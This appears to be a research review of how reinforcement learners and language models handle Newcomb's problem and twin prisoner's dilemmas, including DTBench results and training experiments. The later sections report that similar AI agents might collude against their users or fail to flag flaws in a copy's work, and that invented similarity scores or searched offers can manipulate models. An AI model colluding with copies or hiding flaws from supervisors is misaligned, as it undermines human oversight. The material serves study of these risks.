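Some learners take only one of Newcomb's boxes. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that unmodified algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility. The difference probably lies in what the predictor forecasts. If she forecasts the act itself with 99% accuracy, a learner that takes one box finds it full 99 times in 100, and soon learns to take only that box. Bell and colleagues accept that this version is an ordinary learning problem, but they think their own, in which she forecasts the probability of each act, is more realistic for AI. A program can make its individual acts hard to foresee, but anyone with its code may still be able to work out the probabilities.

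Ratifiability also comes from designing the learner to assign values to acts. In earlier work that Bell and colleagues describe, learners assigned values to whole policies and ended up with the best policy they had considered. A builder who wants one-boxing can therefore get it from learning, but the system has to learn the values of policies rather than acts.

The source of the reward also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected value. The agent uses its own decision theory to pursue a high score, while the overseer's decision theory determines the scores. Either theory can describe the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation, so a company could unintentionally pass on its graders' decision theory to the agent.

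### An agent that prepares for the worst

A builder can also design the agent to compare policies from the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that assigns probabilities to only some of its uncertainty. For the rest, it keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. Its learning rule is meant to make it dynamically consistent. When an observation rules out some possible futures, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops them from its calculations, but this agent adds in the value it would have received in them, so that it keeps ranking policies as it did before the observation.

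In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is *A*, always taking only the opaque box pays $10*A* on average, and always taking both pays $11 − $10*A*. The two averages are equal at 55% accuracy. The agent took only the opaque box above that level and both below it, which is optimal.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent therefore had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to which it could apply its worst-case rule. It succeeded because it compared policies by their average results, as an FDT agent would.

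Another experiment tests the worst-case rule itself. The agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that started with a fixed belief about how common risky worlds are. They measured regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its world.

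| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs and far better than one with badly wrong beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gives it about a hundred times as much regret. Causalists who repair their theory with a worst-case rule face the same drawback.

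A further test shows what the caution buys. One arm pays out with a probability somewhere between 30% and 70%, the other between 40% and 80%, and an adversary may reset both before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it at least 40%, and would go on doing so however well the first arm had been paying. Nobody can lure it with early wins. (A Bayesian agent that thought all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also choose the second arm.)

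### What language models answer

Language models are first trained on human writing that includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test what models had learned from it. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test skill, such as identifying which option a given theory recommends. The other 130 test attitude, such as whether the model itself would take one box. The distinction matters because a model could apply CDT perfectly and reject it, or endorse EDT without being able to work out what it recommends.

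The 2024 study found that models with more skill, and more capable models in general, were more likely to favour one-boxing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports that this pattern has lasted. In Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, greater capability was associated with attitudes more favourable to EDT. The skill questions have become easy. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing.

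In informal tests, major LLMs have favored one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. jacktlab's *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported this for the models of 2025. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* then tested seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven took one box. The six that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, though some evidentialists argue that EDT, properly applied, also recommends both.

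A follow-up question, which replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001, gives some reason to doubt that the models were following a decision theory. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both. Only DeepSeek's and Kimi's models switched. Grok 4 calculated almost exactly these figures and still took one box. The post suggests that Grok may have been more principled, but none of the three theories supports its choice. Taking one box would be right only if the predictor were correct more than 99.95% of the time.

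Some of DTBench's attitude questions measure more than decision theory. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, reviewed those on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. In one, an assistant notices that a program will train an agent to follow CDT and has to say whether it must warn the programmer. Opus answered "No" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but a model could give it for reasons unrelated to CDT. Of the 17 remaining questions, EDT and FDT clearly differ on only a few. The questions therefore measure whether a model rejects CDT much better than they measure what it would put in CDT's place. This gap matters to a builder because an EDT agent pays the researcher in Evidential Blackmail and an FDT agent doesn't.

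### Training against copies

Later training can change what models learn from text. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

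The experimenters sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They then reinforced responses that beat the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and scores (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and scores 16/15, or about 1.07. The average is 0.5, so training strengthens defection. If all 16 cooperate, each scores 1, but none beats the average, so none is reinforced.

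After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way.

This fits the earlier theory well. Bell and colleagues show that when an agent plays a symmetric game against its own policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly the Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Their theorem covers value-based learners and Kimi was trained with a different method, but both methods evaluate each act while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed.

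The experiment shows that the effect is possible but gives little evidence of its size in practice. It used a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to find. According to the post, companies are very unlikely to train models on literal twin dilemmas, and broader multi-agent training may exert much weaker pressure, although there may be far more of it. A reader of the post who prefers FDT suspected that FDT recommends defecting in this set-up. If so, the model may have learned the right act and attributed it to the wrong theory.

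Kimi's answers after training also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the trained model answered yes 18 times out of 20, up from none before training. It never answered yes when asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma.

### Cooperation on the strength of a number

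In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues published a study that tested language models' choices rather than their opinions. Nine models played a single prisoner's dilemma for points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The experimenters told each model that the other player's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They also stressed that both players were trying to maximise their own points. They collected ten answers at each level.

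An agent that reasons evidentially can use the percentage to decide whether to cooperate. Let *s* be the chance that the other player does whatever the agent does, and suppose the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. A CDT agent defects whatever the value of *s*.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When similarity was mentioned, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, often giving the causal argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at higher levels of similarity. GPT-4o chose roughly at random.

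Some of this behavior looks like real calculation. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5, which lowers the threshold to 20%, the models that responded to similarity began cooperating at lower similarity scores. Gemini 3 Flash switched more sharply when it had more time to reason. Other results don't fit this explanation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage *difference*, Claude defected at every level and Google's Gemma 4 cooperated only when the difference was zero.

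They then told the models where the score came from. Seven of the sources were existing test sets, including the Newcomb-like questions, which should be among the most informative about how a player will treat a copy. Two others were random coin tosses and die rolls. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma treated the random scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%.

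Kundu and colleagues also computed real scores for five of the models by comparing their answers to 150 questions from each of four test sets. They gave the models these scores and had them play one another. The average payoff was 1.43 points with scores from the Newcomb-like questions, 1.73 with those from moral dilemmas, and 1.02 with those from very hard exam questions. Since the models mostly ignored where the scores came from, these differences probably reflect how high the scores were rather than what they were evidence of.

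A model that cooperates because of a coin toss is responding to the word "similar" rather than to a real link between the two players' choices, and anyone who can invent a similarity score can exploit it. Kundu and colleagues warn about fabricated scores and say that similar agents might collude against their users. A 2022 evaluation of language models had already described one-boxing as a possible problem for supervising advanced AI, since a model that reasons this way might not point out flaws in another copy's work.

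### Puzzles and deployment

A model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem may not act the same way when a similar situation arises unannounced. jacktlab found in pilot tests that models endorsed cooperating with a twin less often than one-boxing, although the two problems have nearly the same structure, and pointed out that the reasons an AI gives may not be its real ones. Newcomb's problem is also famous, so a model may be repeating the answer it has read most often. A deployed agent negotiating a delivery date with another copy of itself won't be presented with boxes or a predictor, and it may never notice that its choice is evidence about the other copy's.

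Most of the conditions in this debate are claims about every case, but a test set includes only a sample of the cases its writers thought of. A good sample may be enough to measure general accuracy, but a seller who wants to exploit a model can run it on thousands of invented offers, keep the one that works, and make that offer to every copy of the model.
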